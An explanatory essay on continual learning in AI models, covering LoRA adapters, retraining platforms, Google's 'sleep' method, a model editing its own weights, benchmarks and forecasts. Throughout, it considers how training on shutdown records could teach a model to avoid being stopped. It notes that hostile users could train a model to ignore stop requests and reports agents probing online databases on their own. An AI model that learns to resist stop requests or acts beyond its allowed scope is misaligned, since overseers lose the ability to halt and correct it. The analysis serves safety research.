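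Businesses can already adapt some models to their own work. Google's Vertex AI platform lets them tune Gemini models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, according to Transformer. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction made from two thin matrices:

W_adapted = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, made up of B and A, contains about 131,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model, so a bad update is easy to reverse. However, according to Transformer, small corrections can't handle large changes in skill.

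Tuning a model once produces another frozen model. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells software that keeps retraining the model. Inc. Russia reports that clients connect an open model to their applications and collect data on its performance, which the platform uses to retrain the model automatically. Harvey uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis, and Rogo uses it for valuing businesses. Trajectory's founders say people keep control of the training.

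Harvey apparently uses both Trajectory and Anthropic's review of past sessions, so its agents may be learning both through notes and through changes to their weights.

With a model like this, one organisation's shutdown habits could have a large effect. The engineer's stops would be a tiny fraction of the sessions in Composer's training data, but if her company trained its own model, they could be most of the evidence about stopping. If the company's software counted a cancelled job as poor performance, the model could learn to avoid cancellations by its staff in particular.

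### Frontier models that keep changing

Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe the most relevant recent method for moving what a model learns in context into its weights. Google Research published a post about their method on 27 October 2026, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes in detail:

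1. While the model is awake, it takes input and holds new information in fast, short-term memory.
2. During sleep, it takes no input. The software activates unused groups of weights and trains them to reproduce what the short-term memory held.
3. It resets the short-term memory so that the model can use that capacity again.
4. The model then "dreams". It generates practice text by mixing knowledge from different areas, and the software filters this text and trains the model on what remains.

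(Anthropic's Dreams, despite the name, rewrites notes and leaves the weights alone.)

When the model learned to translate several new languages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell. But the experiments used open models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users. Google hasn't said whether it will use the method in a product. The people who run the system also set its training rules.

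Search Engine Journal points out that a false fact is easy to correct before the next sleep phase and hard to remove afterwards. An operator could likewise review shutdown records before that phase, while they are still in short-term memory, if someone has built a way to read them.

In a more radical experiment reported in November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights, some graded maths answers and a programming workspace, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In eight sessions under the main procedure, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. No one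 appears to have replicated the result, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

### When written notes are enough

Developers would have little reason to accept the extra risk of weight updates if notes could do everything that weight updates can. In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues tested whether they can by comparing eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, in four situations that change over time. Two of the methods do not change the weights. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE edits a file of advice.

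| What changed | How the text methods did | What worked better, if anything |
|---|---|---|
| The model moved between three unrelated subjects | They learned quickly, then lost much of the gain at the next subject | Self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its previous version |
| Some facts in Wikipedia changed and others didn't | They learned the most new facts but damaged knowledge of unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning, which learned less but preserved old facts better |
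| The model looked for weak patterns in company reports | They did worse on future years | Self-distillation, with about 62 per cent accuracy on future years by 2020 |
| An agent carried out a chain of linked tasks in an email program | Advice raised success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent | No direct comparison, because the weight updates used a smaller model |

The text methods clearly helped in the email tasks, where the agent kept doing one kind of work and could reuse a procedure from earlier attempts. Even there, success fell close to zero by the tenth step. Some of the forgetting in the other tests may come from rewriting a single text, so an agent with separate files for each subject might keep its older advice.

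On this evidence, a note should be enough for a rule about who may stop the migration, because the rule is an explicit procedure that the agent can reuse. A pattern such as "users often resume after a stop" is more like the company reports, because it is spread thinly across many sessions. A learning loop may pick up such patterns more easily, but it could also get them wrong. Reinforcement learning did badly on the reports because the rewards were noisy, and an unexplained stop is also a noisy reward.

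The benchmark *Continual-ARC* (November 2026) gives stronger support to weight updates. It tests whether a system improves over 200 tasks, about as many as one person or a small team might provide. Most off-the-shelf agent programs didn't measurably learn, but DAgger, a method that trains the weights, did. However, DAgger needs a stronger model as a teacher, one that reveals its reasoning, and a company training its best model may not have one. The benchmark also covers only one kind of task, and Mirtaheri and colleagues found large gains from putting earlier attempts into the context.

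### What speeds adoption up

The main pressure to deploy AI systems that learn continually is commercial. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show and found that they didn't improve with practice the way his human editors had. He compares relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving notes for the next, which wouldn't teach anyone to play. He estimated in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. A model that could learn on the job would be far more valuable, especially if it combined the experience of all its copies.

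Longer jobs add to the pressure to deploy such systems because they produce more to remember. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a million tokens of context can hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, at two images a second and 250 tokens an image. Ten billion tokens would hold about eight months. If text alone were enough, a year of work might fit into roughly 35 million tokens.

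A very long context would let a model learn without changing its weights. Epoch AI reported that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year, a rate that would take them from one million to ten billion tokens in under three years. But Transformer found in January 2026 that the long windows several companies advertised were still around 1 to 2 million tokens, and Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted about 2 million. Cost is part of the reason. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could handle 10 million tokens but chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

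### What slows it down

Forgetting is the oldest technical obstacle to updating weights. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents its approach as a way to reduce forgetting or even avoid it completely. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The evidence so far doesn't settle how much forgetting can be reduced in a model of frontier size.

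Privacy is a reason to store memories as notes rather than train a model on them, because notes are easier to delete. A developer that trains a shared model on private sessions may be unable to remove them completely if later asked to.

Separate weights for each customer would keep their data apart but require a lot of storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight, so full copies for a million users would need a million terabytes. Adapters of 100 megabytes each would need 100 terabytes. Companies can therefore offer personal adapters much sooner than personal models, though they would still have to manage a million of them.

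Every change also requires new tests. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging model. If a person also had to approve every new version, as Fan and colleagues want for their self-edited models, a cycle as short as Cursor's would be hard to sustain.

Transformer notes that if a model learned directly from every piece of feedback, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist. They could teach it to ignore stop requests in the same way.

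### The forecasts and how they have fared

Patel wrote in June 2025 that it was hard to see how models could learn on the job "within the next few years". He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn as easily as a person in any white-collar job, and expected a "broken early version" well before that.

A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, replied that he saw a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research. In the scenario, developers add a training run every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. By March 2026, Cursor was already updating Composer more than once a day, though only for coding.

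Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic than Patel. In an interview released on 30 July 2025 (Transformer dates the remark to August), he described continual learning as "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems" (transcript in Singju Post, 2025). He said there was "maybe some evidence" for this, and mentioned longer contexts and ways to update the weights. In early 2026, he told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that models already learn very well within a million-token context.

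Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the podcast No Priors that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way."

With less than a month of 2026 left, there is no public evidence that this has happened. Memory products have improved and a few companies retrain models on data from their use, but the leading general-purpose models still appear to be frozen between releases, and most of the agent programs in *Continual-ARC* failed to learn. Someone could claim partial success because "satisfying" is vague, and a laboratory might have made progress it hasn't announced.

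Patel's later comments don't clearly change his predicted date. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term" and "explosively bullish in the long term". By August 2026 he was publishing predictions about an era of continual learning, but he still doubted that AI systems could do whole jobs as well as people if they could carry only text files between sessions.

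Most of these forecasts are about when AI systems will learn as well as people do, but past shutdowns could affect a system's later behaviour with much less learning ability than that. A developer could repeatedly fine-tune a frontier model on its users' sessions, and even if the model lost some old skills in the process, the training could still change how it responds to being stopped. 2032 is therefore too late a date to plan around. The obstacles to this kind of repeated training are mainly cost, privacy and testing, and a company could decide to accept them without a scientific breakthrough.

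Search Engine Journal proposes watching Google's model announcements for mentions of updates between releases or continual learning in production. If none appears within about 18 months (roughly spring 2028), the sleep method will still be a research project.

### Use inside laboratories first

An AI company could use a model with unlimited weight updates internally well before selling one. It could give all its staff the same changing model, so it wouldn't need separate weights for millions of customers. It would own most of the data, its users would be less likely to sabotage the training, and engineers could quickly restore an old version. A model that learned how the company does research might also be worth using even if it was too unreliable to sell.

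If models learned mainly from deployment, competition should push companies to release them earlier. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If Mythos had been that kind of model, a competitor that released a weaker one in February would have gained four months of experience with real customers.

Both arguments could be right. A company might reserve the model that learns most from use for its own researchers and periodically sell frozen copies of it. Customers would then use a model shaped by shutdowns inside the company, but it would not learn from being shut down by customers. The internal shutdowns could be frequent, since engineers have many reasons to stop experimental agents.

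Outsiders would see little of this. In early December 2026, Anthropic published capability scores and pretraining losses for its models, including three unreleased ones from August, September and November, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI had published its own loss curves two weeks earlier. Such figures show that the companies have stronger models internally. But pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, so it wouldn't show whether the company then updated the model from its staff's work.

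Incidents can reveal more, but often late. AI Central reported in October that OpenAI's agents had been probing online databases on their own since at least March. A gradual change in how readily an internal model stops when asked might cause no incident. Outside testers could measure how the released copy responds to stop requests, but they would need the company's records of weight updates and of how it handled interrupted sessions to connect that response to earlier shutdowns.
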